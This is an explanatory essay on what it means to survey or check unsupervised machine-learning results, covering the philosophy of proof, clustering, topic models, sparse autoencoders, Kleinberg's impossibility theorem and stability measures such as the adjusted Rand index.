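# Unsupervised machine learning results that people cannot survey, and how they can be checked and explained

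## What it means to survey a result, and what unsupervised learning produces

Unsupervised learning is machine learning that looks for structure in data without being given the right answers. When a program learns to tell cats from dogs by studying photographs that people have marked "cat" or "dog", the learning is supervised. If the program gets the same photographs unmarked and has to group them by likeness alone, the learning is unsupervised. Biologists use such methods to sort cells into types, historians to find themes in newspaper archives, and AI researchers to look for recognisable parts inside neural networks.

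The results can be enormous. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the internal activity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into recurring parts, called features. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, written as a long list of numbers. The largest version had about 34 million features. A person who spent one minute on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to look at them all.

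Such a dictionary lacks what philosophers of mathematics call surveyability. A result is surveyable when a person can take it in, copy it, and tell with certainty whether the copy is the same. The term comes from arguments about mathematical proof in the 1920s and 1930s, and its meaning is narrower than it sounds.

### Signs, strokes and proofs

The mathematician David Hilbert wanted to put the foundations of mathematics beyond dispute. In 1922 he argued that logical inference is certain only if it operates on objects that people can survey in all their parts before they apply any theory. The objects he proposed were signs on paper, such as the number signs 1, 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on. "2" and "3" abbreviate such signs, and "3 > 2" means that the sign 1+1+1 extends further than the sign 1+1, which anyone can see. *“Surveyability” in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing* (Floyd, 2023) connects this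 with Hilbert's hope of ending controversy, since anyone who wanted to refute him would have to show exactly where his error lay.

Alan Turing took the idea into his 1936 paper on computable numbers, which works out what a machine can compute by asking what a human clerk does when calculating by a fixed rule. Turing allowed his clerk only finitely many symbols. With infinitely many, some would differ by an arbitrarily small amount, and the clerk could no longer be sure which one was on the page. Long strings of symbols bring the same trouble back. Turing's own example was a row of sixteen nines beside a row of fifteen. Floyd uses strokes:

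```
||||||||||        |||||||||||
```

There are ten strokes on the left and eleven on the right, but almost everybody has to count them to know that. Psychologists call recognizing the number of things without counting "subitizing", and Floyd says it is easy for up to about four things. Past that, people need a technique, such as counting or using Arabic numerals. People can tell 10 from 11 at a glance, but not the strokes those numerals stand for. So whether people can survey something depends partly on how they write it down and on what they have learned to do with it.

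Turing also wanted the work to be impersonal, so that it does not depend on what the clerk keeps in his head. The clerk can stop, go away and forget all about the calculation, provided that he leaves a note of instructions for carrying on.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose 1939 Cambridge lectures Turing attended, applied the requirement to whole proofs instead of signs. In the *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* he reserves the word "proof" for a structure that is easy to reproduce, and he adds that people must be able to decide with certainty whether they have the same proof in front of them twice. Two copies may differ in handwriting or ink colour. If copying a proof meant matching an exact shade of colour, the proof would fail the requirement, because people cannot tell with certainty whether two shades are exactly the same.

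Mühlhölzer (2006), in *A mathematical proof must be surveyable*, gave this passage its most careful reading, and both Floyd and Landsman and Singh (2023), in *Is mathematics a game?*, repeat the four elements that he found in it:

- A proof is something people can reproduce. It is never a one-off event.
- Reproducing it is an easy task.
- People can decide with certainty whether what they have produced is the same proof.
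- The reproducing is like copying a picture.

Nordmann's *Proof as experiment in Wittgenstein* contrasts two ways of regarding a proof, as a picture and as an experiment that somebody undergoes. Someone who copies a picture reproduces its pattern, and the copy is right if the pattern is right. The picture is like a calculation on paper, where everything is there to be seen. To reproduce an experiment, one sets up the conditions again and waits to find out what happens. Rerunning a learning algorithm is much more like repeating an experiment, which matters when people try to reproduce what it found.

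None of the four elements requires understanding. A clerk who knows no mathematics could satisfy all of them by copying a page of symbols and comparing the copy with the original line by line. Mühlhölzer accepts this. Floyd quotes him as saying that surveyability has "a purely formal sense that has nothing to do with understanding", or at least nothing to do with mathematical understanding. She calls his reading minimalist and finds it useful, though she thinks Hilbert also wanted proofs that are directly intelligible. The four elements don't settle whether people must understand a result before they rely on it.

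Commentators disagree about how far Hilbert and Wittgenstein meant the same thing. Landsman and Singh think that their demands were almost opposite. Hilbert made proofs secure by writing them in elementary signs, and for Wittgenstein exactly this made them unsurveyable, because the proofs became so long. The standard example is *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead set out to derive mathematics from logic and needed hundreds of pages, preparations included, to reach 1 + 1 = 2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* puts the exchange in terms of a loss: proofs in this style may gain precision, but they lose perspicuity. Mühlhölzer sees remarkable similarities between the two men and locates the difference in what Wittgenstein did with the idea, which was to criticise such foundational systems. With proof-patterns of that length,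 it is unclear what counts as the same pattern again. And when mathematicians do make the patterns manageable, they use concepts from outside the system that was supposed to be the foundation. They count the variables, for instance, and apply ordinary arithmetic. (Floyd reads this as an exploration of what the foundational project comes to, and denies that it was meant as a refutation.)

Much of the opposition between Hilbert and Wittgenstein looks like a difference of scale, since Hilbert's test applies to the single sign and Wittgenstein's to the whole. A long proof in elementary signs passes Hilbert's test and fails Wittgenstein's, and so does the dictionary of 34 million features. (Landsman and Singh are stricter about computer-assisted proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, which they think are hardly surveyable in either sense.) Every digit in the dictionary's file is plain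 enough for Hilbert's test, but no person can take in the whole file. A computer can copy it and confirm that all the digits match, which is a way of securing sameness in the spirit of counting strokes. This establishes that the two files are identical, but not whether starting over would produce the same features or whether they were worth having.

### Where checking ends

People who have a technique for checking a result still have to decide how many times to apply it. Wittgenstein (1969) considers this problem for simple multiplication in *On Certainty*. "Perhaps I shall do a multiplication twice to make sure," he writes in §77, or perhaps get someone else to work it over. He then asks whether he would work it over twenty times or get twenty people to do it, whether it is negligent to stop sooner, and whether the result would really be more certain after twenty checks. In §78 he asks whether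 he can give a reason why it would not be, and he doesn't give one.

Statistically, repeating a calculation does increase certainty. If each person makes a mistake in one of every hundred multiplications, and the mistakes are independent, two people will both get the same multiplication wrong about once in ten thousand times. Even then, they will agree only if they get the same wrong number. A third check lowers the figure again. But repetition only guards against errors that the checkers make separately. If the person who set the multiplication misread an invoice, twenty careful people will agree on the wrong amount. And long before the twentieth check, the doubt that repetition can reduce is too small for anyone to act on.

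Wittgenstein asks what people are doing when they stop checking a calculation. In §212 he observes that in certain circumstances we regard a calculation as sufficiently checked. We may cite experience to justify this, but experience could have deceived us. Justification has to end somewhere, and what remains is that this is how we calculate. In §204 he says that justification ends in a way of acting, rather than in a kind of seeing in which certain propositions strike us as true. Elsewhere in the notes he calls treating a calculation as fixed "only a decision for a practical purpose."

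People stop checking a multiplication after one or two workings because they have had years of the same schooling as everyone around them and because their answers nearly always agree. The notes therefore don't imply that someone analysing data may stop checking wherever they please. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein thought that the existence of mathematics presupposes agreement within a community. He remarked that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether somebody has followed a rule. Floyd reports that Mühlhölzer calls the passage in §77 "Wittgenstein's multiplication problem", and that on his account people who re-checked endlessly would no longer be calculating. Floyd extends the thought to calculations that need many people or machines. People may have to check the machines, and other machines may have to check the first ones, but the checking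 must end, and it must reach the same result each time or, for a vast calculation, results that agree within a known margin of error.

Suppose that instead of two people multiplying, we have two analysts dividing the same records of ten thousand patients into groups, and they get different groups. Neither has necessarily made a slip. They may have chosen different measures of similarity or different numbers of groups, and they have no shared training to help them decide which choice was wrong. The settled practice that lets people finish checking a multiplication is largely missing here, and people would have to build it.

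### Floyd's remark on unsupervised algorithms

Floyd's paper is a historical study that discusses present-day AI only in one short paragraph near the end. There she writes that AI may bring people results they cannot easily survey if it uses unsupervised learning algorithms. She suggests that "we could work over our procedures" with such results and agree to handle the situation in a variety of ways. Some of those ways would involve explanation, by which she means making results intelligible. Others would rely only on the minimal notion of surveyability she takes from Mühlhölzer, in which people reproduce the result with confidence, as one copies a picture or model, and communicate about it in a way that is impersonal and comes to an end.

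The translators of *On Certainty* also use "work over" for what the second person does to the multiplication. In her paragraph, agreement can include either of the other two. People agree on how to deal with a result, and what they agree on may be an explanation of it or only a procedure for getting it again.

It would be unfair to treat Floyd's brief remark as a theory. She names no particular algorithm, gives no example, and doesn't say how anyone would decide that a reproduction had succeeded. She also ties the difficulty to *unsupervised* algorithms without saying why. Size can't be the whole reason, because an image classifier trained on labelled photographs also contains millions of numbers that nobody reads. But its users can check its outputs against an independent list of correct ones without examining those numbers. In unsupervised learning, the groups or features are themselves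 the output, and the data come with no such list. How much trouble this causes depends on what the methods return.

### What goes in and what comes out

In most applications the input is a table in which each row is an item, such as a patient or a cell, and each column is a measurement. The row of numbers for item $i$, denoted $x_i$, can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each measurement.

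**Clustering** divides the items into groups so that the items in a group are similar by a chosen measure. The best-known method, k-means, takes the table and a number of groups $k$, which the analyst picks. It looks for $k$ centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

This sum adds up the squared distance from each item to its nearest centre. The usual procedure starts from $k$ provisional centres. It assigns each item to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the items assigned to it, and repeats until nothing changes. Neither step can increase the sum, so the procedure stops. It may stop at a solution that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists, and the solution it reaches can depend on the starting centres. Trying every possible grouping is infeasible, because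 even a hundred items can be divided into two groups in more than $10^{29}$ ways.

The output is a group number for each item and a centre for each group. Each centre is an average, so it describes a typical member but may not match any actual one. The group numbers are arbitrary labels, so group 1 in one run may be group 3 in the next.

A toy case shows how much the analyst has settled in advance. Four items have one measurement each: 1, 2, 9 and 10. For $k = 2$, the best centres are 1.5 and 9.5, the sum of squared distances to them is 1, and the grouping is the one anybody would draw by hand. For $k = 3$, k-means must split one of the pairs, and splitting either pair gives a sum of 0.5. The data give no reason to prefer one split over the other, but the program will return one of them, and it will look as definite as the answer for $k = 2$.

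Hierarchical clustering does not require choosing $k$ beforehand. It takes a table of dissimilarities between all pairs of items and returns a tree, with the whole collection at the root and single items at the tips. A cut near the root might separate cats from dogs, and a lower cut might separate breeds. The groups from the lower cut always nest inside those from the higher one. K-means runs separately for each $k$, so its clusters for a larger $k$ need not nest inside those for a smaller $k$.

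**Dimension reduction** takes a table with many columns and returns one with few, often two, so that people can plot the items as a map. Principal component analysis is the oldest common method. After subtracting the average from each column, it finds a small set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $W$, that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - W W^{\top} x_i \rVert^2$$

Here $W^{\top} x_i$ is the item's short description, its position on the map, and multiplying by $W$ turns that description back into a full row of measurements. The method keeps the directions that lose least in this round trip. Newer methods, such as t-SNE and UMAP, are designed mainly to keep near neighbours close together rather than to preserve the whole layout, so a wide gap between two clumps on such a map may mean little. The output is a picture, but that alone doesn't meet Wittgenstein's requirement,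 because a reader can't always tell by looking whether its clumps are the same as those on another map of the same data, turned and stretched.

**Topic models** work on collections of text. The input is a count of how often each word occurs in each document, together with the number of topics that the analyst wants. Most topic models ignore the order of the words. The output has two parts: a set of topics, each of which gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, and for each document the proportions in which it mixes the topics. In the standard version the probability of finding word $w$ in document $d$ is

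$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_{k} \theta_{dk}\, \phi_{kw}$$

where $\theta_{dk}$ is the share of topic $k$ in the document and $\phi_{kw}$ is the probability of the word within that topic. Suppose a newspaper article is 70 per cent topic A and 30 per cent topic B, and the word "court" has probability 0.001 in A and 0.02 in B. Then "court" should make up about 0.0067 of the article's words, and most of that comes from B. If the likeliest words in B are "judge", "appeal" and "sentence", a reader will want to call it the law topic. That name is the reader's own contribution. The model returned a list of words with numbers beside them.

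Researchers mostly apply sparse autoencoders to language models, which are networks that continue text. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing, adjusting it to give higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The text itself provides the correct answers, so no person has to label anything, and many researchers call this self-supervised learning. The model then usually gets further training with feedback, in which people or other programs rate its answers, or automatic tests check them, and answers that score well become more likely. A finished chatbot is therefore not purely a product of unsupervised learning. But as it processes a text, each of its layers produces a long row of numbers for every token, and developers don't specify what those numbers stand for in either stage of training.

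**A sparse autoencoder** takes these rows of internal activity as its data. It has two halves. The encoder turns a row $x$ into a much longer row $f$ with one entry for each feature in the dictionary, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on to some positive degree. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, and the rebuilt activity $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions that are on, plus a constant. Training adjusts both halves to make the following quantity small, on average over many millions of tokens:

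$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} f_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. Alone, it would give almost no guidance, because a dictionary with more entries than $x$ has numbers can rebuild $x$ perfectly in infinitely many ways. The second term penalizes every active feature, which pushes most activations to zero. The designers also have to control the length of the columns of $W_d$, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. In Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 of the millions of features were active on the average token.

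The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and the penalty $\lambda$, much as the analyst chooses $k$. Training produces the dictionary and, for any stretch of text, a record of which features were active and how strongly. A researcher may look at the passages that activate feature 20,417, say, notice that they all concern bridges, and label it "bridges". Neither term of the training objective depends on whether that label is right, or on whether the feature corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

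## Why there is no answer key for an unsupervised result

A biologist who has sorted ten thousand cells into groups usually has no answer key, meaning an independent list of correct outputs to check the result against. In unsupervised learning, several different results can fit the same data, and nothing in the data marks one of them as correct. The size of the result and the difficulty of following the program don't explain the missing answer key, because supervised learning has both of those problems too.

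### Size

There are five ways to group three items: all together, all apart, or one of the three alone and the other two paired. A fourth item can stand alone, which leaves the five ways of grouping the others. It can join one of them (three choices, each with two ways to group the remaining pair), join two of them (three choices), or join all three. That makes 5 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 15. The same reasoning gives the number of groupings of $n+1$ items from the smaller cases:

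$$B_{n+1} = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} B_k, \qquad B_0 = 1$$

Here $k$ is the number of items outside the new item's group. Mathematicians call these counts the Bell numbers, which grow very fast. Ten items have 115,975 groupings, and a person looking at one per second would need about 32 hours to see them all. Twenty items have about 52 trillion, which would take the same person 1.6 million years. A computer checking a billion per second would finish the groupings of twenty items in about 14 hours, but would need about 27 million years for thirty items.

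A result can be too large to survey and still have an answer key. Suppose a classifier has sorted a billion photographs, and people check a random thousand of its answers and find 50 mistakes. They can estimate that its error rate is about 5 per cent, give or take 1.4 points, without looking at the rest. If a program had clustered the photographs instead, they could not estimate an error rate this way, because they would have no correct group to compare each photograph with.

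### Opaque steps

*Practice Makes Human* (2025), a chapter in a book on Wittgenstein and AI, uses decision trees to show that a program can be too big to survey and still not be opaque. A decision tree is a branching set of questions, such as whether a patient's temperature is above 38°C, whose answers lead to a verdict. Nobody can take in a tree with a million questions at a glance, but a doctor can follow one patient's path through it, which may be only about twenty questions long, and object to any question along the way. By contrast, the numbers that make up a neural network are so interconnected that changing one in training can affect millions of others. The chapter concludes that humans essentially cannot know what function such a network computes.

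Anyone with access to a neural network that diagnoses disease can inspect its arithmetic, and a single multiplication is easier to check than a medical question. But a single multiplication isn't a claim about the patient, so it gives a doctor nothing to dispute. If hospital records show which patients turned out to have the disease, people can use them as an answer key and mark the network's diagnoses without understanding how it reached them. K-means is the reverse case. Anyone with a pencil can follow every step of it on a small table, but they have no answer key for marking the result.

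### Four points and a choice of units

Suppose we use k-means to split the points (0,0), (0,2), (3,0) and (3,2) into two groups. There are only seven possible splits, few enough to check by hand. If the points that share a first coordinate go together, the centres are (0,1) and (3,1), every point is at distance 1 from its centre, and the sum of squared distances is 4. If the points that share a second coordinate go together, the centres are (1.5,0) and (1.5,2), every distance is 1.5, and the sum is 9. The other five splits also have sums above 4, so pairing the points that share a first coordinate is the best split by the k-means criterion.

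Dividing the first coordinate by 3 leaves the loss from pairing by the first coordinate at 4 but lowers the loss from pairing by the second to 1, so pairing by the second becomes the best grouping.

| First coordinate | Cost of pairing by first coordinate | Cost of pairing by second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| as given | 4 | 9 |
| divided by 3 | 4 | 1 |
| divided by 1.5 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the points stand for four fish. The first coordinate is how many feet longer each fish is than the shortest, and the second is how many kilograms heavier it is than the lightest. Dividing the first coordinate by 3 converts it from feet to yards. An analyst who works in feet groups fish of the same length, while one who works in yards groups fish of the same weight. Both do the arithmetic correctly, and the four rows of numbers give no reason to prefer feet or yards. If someone had recorded the species of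 each fish, the analysts could check whose groups matched the species.

The usual remedy is to rescale the measurements so that they all have the same spread. Dividing the first coordinate by 1.5 does this and turns the rectangle into a square. Both pairings then score 4, and the program returns whichever one its starting centres lead to. Choosing equal spread is also a judgement that a typical difference in length should count as much as a typical difference in weight. Someone who packs the fish into boxes may care only about length, and someone who sells them by the kilo only about weight. Each has a good reason to prefer one of the groupings, but that reason comes from their work and isn't in the table.

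The choice of unit does not always change the groups. If two of the fish were minnows and the other two were pike of about the same size, feet and yards would give the same groups.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Analysts could avoid such disputes if they agreed in advance on the conditions that every good clustering method must meet, and if only one method met them. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, showed that three plausible conditions already rule out every method. He considered methods that take the distances between all pairs of items and return a single grouping. The conditions are:

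- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the grouping.
- *Richness*: for every possible grouping of the items, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- *Consistency*: if distances within groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the method returns the same grouping as before.

Scale invariance asks for less than the fish would need, since it covers only changes that affect all distances alike.

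Suppose that a method meets all three conditions. By richness, there are distances $d_1$ for which it leaves every item on its own, and distances $d_2$ for which it puts all the items in one group. Multiply the distances in $d_2$ by a number large enough that each exceeds the corresponding distance in $d_1$. By scale invariance, the method must still return one group. But one can also reach these enlarged distances by starting from $d_1$ and moving the items further apart. Every item in $d_1$ was in a group of its own, so by consistency the method must still leave every item on its own. It can't return both groupings for the same distances, so no method meets all three conditions.

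The conditions still conflict for four or more items even without the two extreme groupings in this proof, which few analysts would want. This is because, as Kleinberg also showed, a method with scale invariance and consistency can never return a grouping for some distances and a finer version of it for others.

A method can satisfy any two of the conditions. A method that links all items less than a metre apart violates only scale invariance. A method that keeps joining the nearest items until five groups remain violates only richness. A method that links items closer than a tenth of the largest distance violates consistency, because moving two groups further apart can raise the threshold and merge items that were separate.

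In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David argue that clustering can still be defined, although some readers took the theorem to mean it cannot. They blame the consistency condition. Suppose the data form six good groups, which then move apart unevenly until they form three distant pairs. The six groups are no worse than before, but three groups may now describe the data better, and a consistent method cannot switch to them. Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the conditions to scores of how good a grouping is. Consistency then requires only that the original grouping's score not get worse. In this form the conditions are compatible, and several natural scores meet them.

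One such score, the relative margin, uses a representative item from each group. It divides each remaining item's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest, then averages these ratios. The score is the lowest average that any choice of representatives gives, and a lower score is better. When length is measured in feet, pairing fish of the same length scores 0.55 and pairing fish of the same weight scores 0.67. In yards, the scores are 0.50 and 0.45. So a score can meet all the conditions and still reverse its ranking when the units change.

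Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, stay closer to Kleinberg's own conditions but change the output to a tree of nested groups. When two tight subgroups form inside a group, a tree can keep the large group and add the small ones within it, so the method doesn't have to choose between them. They prove that infinitely many methods meet the tree versions of Kleinberg's conditions and also give the same result whatever order the items are listed in. One of these methods is a form of single linkage, which repeatedly joins the groups whose nearest members are closest. The corresponding forms of average linkage and several other standard rules do not meet all the conditions.

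No method in this family produces trees that contain all the groups the others find. But every method finds groups that are far enough apart, and any finite set of these methods will agree on some of those groups. This fits the fish example fairly well, since reasonable methods agree about minnows and pike, while the conditions allow them to differ about the rectangle.

### Recovering hidden factors

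People who use unsupervised learning often hope to recover the separate factors that produced the data, such as the size, brightness and angle of an object in a photograph, with one number for each. Researchers call such a description disentangled. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can recover these factors from arbitrary data without assumptions about both the method and the data.

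A simple case shows why. Suppose that pictures of a disc differ only in size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, that the two are independent, and that both follow the same bell curve around an average of zero. Now define

$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On a plot, the pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ form a round cloud. Switching to $(u, v)$ rotates the cloud by 45 degrees, which leaves its shape unchanged, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Size and brightness can be computed from $u$ and $v$, so a machine could draw the pictures from them just as well. But raising $u$ makes the disc both larger and brighter. No program can determine from the pictures alone which pair of factors is the real one, because both pairs produce the same pictures equally often.

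Locatello and colleagues extend this to any number of independent factors above one, and to clouds that are not round, for which the change of coordinates has to bend as well as turn. In each case, infinitely many alternative descriptions exist in which every new factor mixes all the old ones. No number of unlabelled pictures would show whether the factors are size and brightness or $u$ and $v$. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple method that copies the labels of the most similar known examples approaches the best possible accuracy as labelled examples accumulate.

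Real pictures might still have extra structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues looked for it by training more than 12,000 models on seven collections of images whose factors they knew. They used six methods, with six settings for each and 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a training run). The known factors served as an answer key, which they did not use during training. The seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The team found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the known factors, even when they borrowed settings that had worked on another collection.

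Other researchers have asked which assumptions would be enough to make hidden factors identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data determines them, apart from harmless changes such as their order or units. The classic example is independent component analysis, which assumes that each recording is a weighted sum of independent sources, as when several microphones each pick up a different mixture of the same voices. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) stresses that independence alone is not sufficient. But if the mixing is a weighted sum and the sources don't follow bell curves, they are identifiable. For instance, two evenly spread sources plotted against each other form a square cloud of points, and a tilted square looks different from an upright one.

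If the mixing can be nonlinear, identifiability fails again and researchers have to add information or assumptions. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) lists the main options: a record of when or where each item arose, a restriction on the kinds of mixing, or the assumption that each factor affects only a few of the measurements. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) mentions "labels" as another name for the added record, which fits because a date stamp on each item partly serves as an answer key. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) gives an approximate result for networks that rebuild their inputs perfectly. If the process behind the data hardly stretches or squeezes distances, and the true factors are uncorrelated and equally spread, such a network recovers them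 up to a small error and a rotation. Independent component analysis can then nearly undo the rotation.

Data can sometimes refute an assumption of this kind. If no weighted sums of the microphone signals give independent voices, the simple account of the mixing is wrong. Finding such sums wouldn't confirm that account, because some curved account would fit equally well. The penalty on active features in a sparse autoencoder builds in a similar assumption, that the network's activity consists of a few parts at a time. If that is false of a language model, training will still return a dictionary.

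### Are unsupervised results more objective?

Some people regard unsupervised results as more objective than supervised ones because nobody told the program what to find. The philosopher David Watson sees some truth in this. Suppose researchers give a drug to half of their subjects and measure the activity of thousands of genes. If a clustering program separates treated from untreated subjects without any information about who took the drug, that is arguably better evidence of an effect than the success of a program trained to separate them. With thousands of measurements to choose from, a program that looks for a difference between two sets of people will nearly always find one. But the researchers in this example do have an answer key, the list of who took the drug, and the clustering is impressive because the program did not use that list.

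Watson also considers an extreme form of the opposite view, that because users choose the data, the distance measure and the number of groups, the program may only work out the consequences of their assumptions. He replies that those consequences can still be news to people, since programs can search far more data than people could and find patterns that nobody expected. He compares the objection to calling the printing press redundant because scribes could have copied the same books by hand. This is a good answer to the charge that the results are uninformative, but an unexpected pattern may still be a product of the units.

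A determined user could devise a distance measure to produce any grouping. Watson answers that analysts in practice keep to a few simple measures, and that critics would notice a contrived one. He allows that several plausible groupings will remain. The fish example suggests that this is a large concession, since feet and yards give different groupings and neither unit is contrived.

His most convincing reply is that analysts seldom rely on clustering alone. Cancer researchers who have sorted tumours into groups often go on to compare how long the patients in each group survive, with a statistical test of whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. If the program had no access to the survival times, they serve as a partial answer key. A difference in survival is evidence that the groups matter for patients. It is weaker evidence that they are the right groups, because two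 quite different ways of sorting the same tumours could both pass. (Watson himself wants severe tests, which a result would probably fail if it were wrong.)

Watson had also claimed that clustering can identify natural kinds, meaning divisions that exist in nature, such as the chemical elements. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a blog note from HLRS, a supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, summarises the objection of another philosopher, Tom Sterkenburg, that there is no general guarantee it will. In *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*, Watson (2023) answered that he had meant only that something like clustering is an essential part of any attempt to identify them. This weaker claim doesn't imply that the clusters an algorithm finds are natural kinds.

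Søgaard (2024), in *Is Unsupervised Clustering Somehow Truer?*, argues that clustering has no advantage over supervised classification in this respect, and that supervised classification is at least as justified. He rejects two arguments for clustering as fallacious. According to the No-Bias Argument, supervised classification is more biased. According to the Simplicity-Truth Argument, simplicity, in the sense of having few adjustable parameters, plays a different and more interesting role in clustering. The fish example supports him on bias. People's opinions enter a classifier through the labels and a clustering through the choice of measurements and units, but labels are at least recorded in a file, where others can dispute them one by one.

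*Finding True Clusters* (2020) makes a more modest case for simplicity. It treats the truth about clusters as a matter of geometrical shapes. On this account, paying attention to simplicity helps analysts know which algorithm can find which shapes, though simplicity is not a sign of truth. K-means, for example, favours compact, round groups and may cut a long, thin one in half. Knowing this is useful to someone who already has grounds for expecting a certain shape.

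Social scientists have had a similar argument about texts. Pääkkönen and Ylikoski (2020), in *Humanistic interpretation and machine learning*, describe how the sociologist Richard Biernacki tried to replicate three well-known studies that sorted texts into categories. He found that the researchers had applied the categories unsystematically, in ways that confirmed their theories. Topic models seemed to avoid this problem, because the program finds patterns of words before anyone interprets them. Pääkkönen and Ylikoski distinguish topic realists, who treat topics as really present in the texts, from topic instrumentalists, who treat them as tools for exploring the texts. They argue that, on either view, a model provides evidence for a claim about society only if researchers also read and interpret the texts themselves.

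Suppose a topic's most likely words are "judge", "appeal" and "sentence", and its share of a newspaper's text doubles in ten years. A realist might report that coverage of the law has doubled. But the growth could come from reviews of courtroom dramas, and somebody has to read the articles to find out. An instrumentalist would use the topic to choose which articles to read, so reading is part of the method from the start.

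Pääkkönen and Ylikoski think that topic models can make interpretation more objective, because they give researchers better ways to justify an interpretation to others. A critic who suspects that a historian picked out convenient passages can look up the model's settings, change them, and see whether the interpretation still holds. More than one interpretation may hold, since on their account the models don't reduce the number of rival readings that the same texts allow.

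## Repeating the analysis and comparing the results

An analyst who has no correct answers to compare against can still repeat the analysis and check whether it finds the same groups. Running the same program on the same data with the same random seed tests little beyond whether the computer gives consistent output. To learn about the groups, the analyst has to change something that should not matter, such as the seed, the choice of patients in the sample, or a setting that could reasonably have been different. Stability is the degree to which the result stays the same after such a change.

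### Changing something and running it again

*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the usual procedure. The analyst makes many altered copies of the data, each by drawing a random subset of the items or adding a little noise to the measurements. A clustering program divides every copy into $k$ groups, and the analyst compares the results pair by pair and averages the disagreement. Many people repeat this for a range of values of $k$ and keep the value that gives the least disagreement.

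The analyst has to judge how much to alter the copies. Copies that differ too much from the original may lose the structure the analyst hopes to find, but if they hardly differ, the program will return the same groups whether or not those groups are meaningful. Scores for different values of $k$ are also hard to compare, because disagreement tends to grow with $k$ even when the data contain no groups. Some analysts correct for this by dividing each score by the disagreement they get on data without groups, though in von Luxburg's experience the correction often has no effect.

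Repeating an analysis tests only the choices that change between runs. For example, an analysis of the lengths and weights of fish might group them by length with length in feet, but by weight with length in yards. Someone who drew a thousand samples and measured length in feet every time would never find this out.

### Scoring the agreement

Group numbers are arbitrary, so an analyst can't compare two results by checking whether each item has kept its number. The analyst can instead renumber the groups in the second result to match the first as well as possible, then count the items whose numbers still differ. Another option is to ignore the numbers and check, for each pair of items, whether the two share a group in both results.

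The adjusted Rand index works with pairs. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of items that are in group $i$ of the first result and group $j$ of the second, let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the sizes of those groups, and let $n$ be the number of items. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - E}, \qquad A=\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}, \quad B=\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}, \quad E=\frac{AB}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

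$A$ is the number of pairs of items that share a group in the first result, and $B$ is the number in the second. The sum over $n_{ij}$ counts the pairs that share a group in both. $E$ is the expected number of such pairs if the items were assigned to groups at random, with the group sizes unchanged.

Suppose that one run divides six items into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and the next run divides them into {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. The first result puts 3 + 3 = 6 pairs together, and the second puts 1 + 6 = 7 together. Four pairs are together in both: 1 with 2, and the three pairs among 4, 5 and 6. There are 15 pairs in all, so $E$ is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and the index is

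$$\frac{4 - 2.8}{6.5 - 2.8} = \frac{1.2}{3.7} \approx 0.32$$

Without the correction for chance, the agreement would look much better. Six further pairs are apart in both results, so the two runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67 per cent. But two random groupings of these sizes would agree on about half of the pairs by chance. The index can also fall below zero. Comparing the four fish grouped by length with the same fish grouped by weight gives −0.5, because no two fish are together in both groupings.

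Two results that score 1 are the same grouping. When the score is lower, people have to decide how much difference to overlook, so sameness is no longer the yes-or-no matter that Mühlhölzer's account of proof requires.

If the two runs used different samples, the analyst can compare them on the items they share. With k-means, the analyst can also assign each item missing from a run to that run's group with the nearest centre, then compare the results on all the items.

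### Consensus clustering and the held-out test

Consensus clustering combines the slightly different groupings from repeated runs into a single result that is easier to report. For each pair of items, the analyst calculates the share of runs in which the two fall in the same group, counting only runs that included both. The analyst then uses these shares as the measure of similarity for a final clustering.

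The shares are often more useful than the final groups. For the four items from earlier, with measurements 1, 2, 9 and 10, asking for three groups forces an arbitrary split. Over many runs, 1 and 2 will be together about half the time, as will 9 and 10, and no other pair will ever be together. An analyst who saw a single run would report three groups, but the table shows that there are two pairs and that each run splits one of them arbitrarily.

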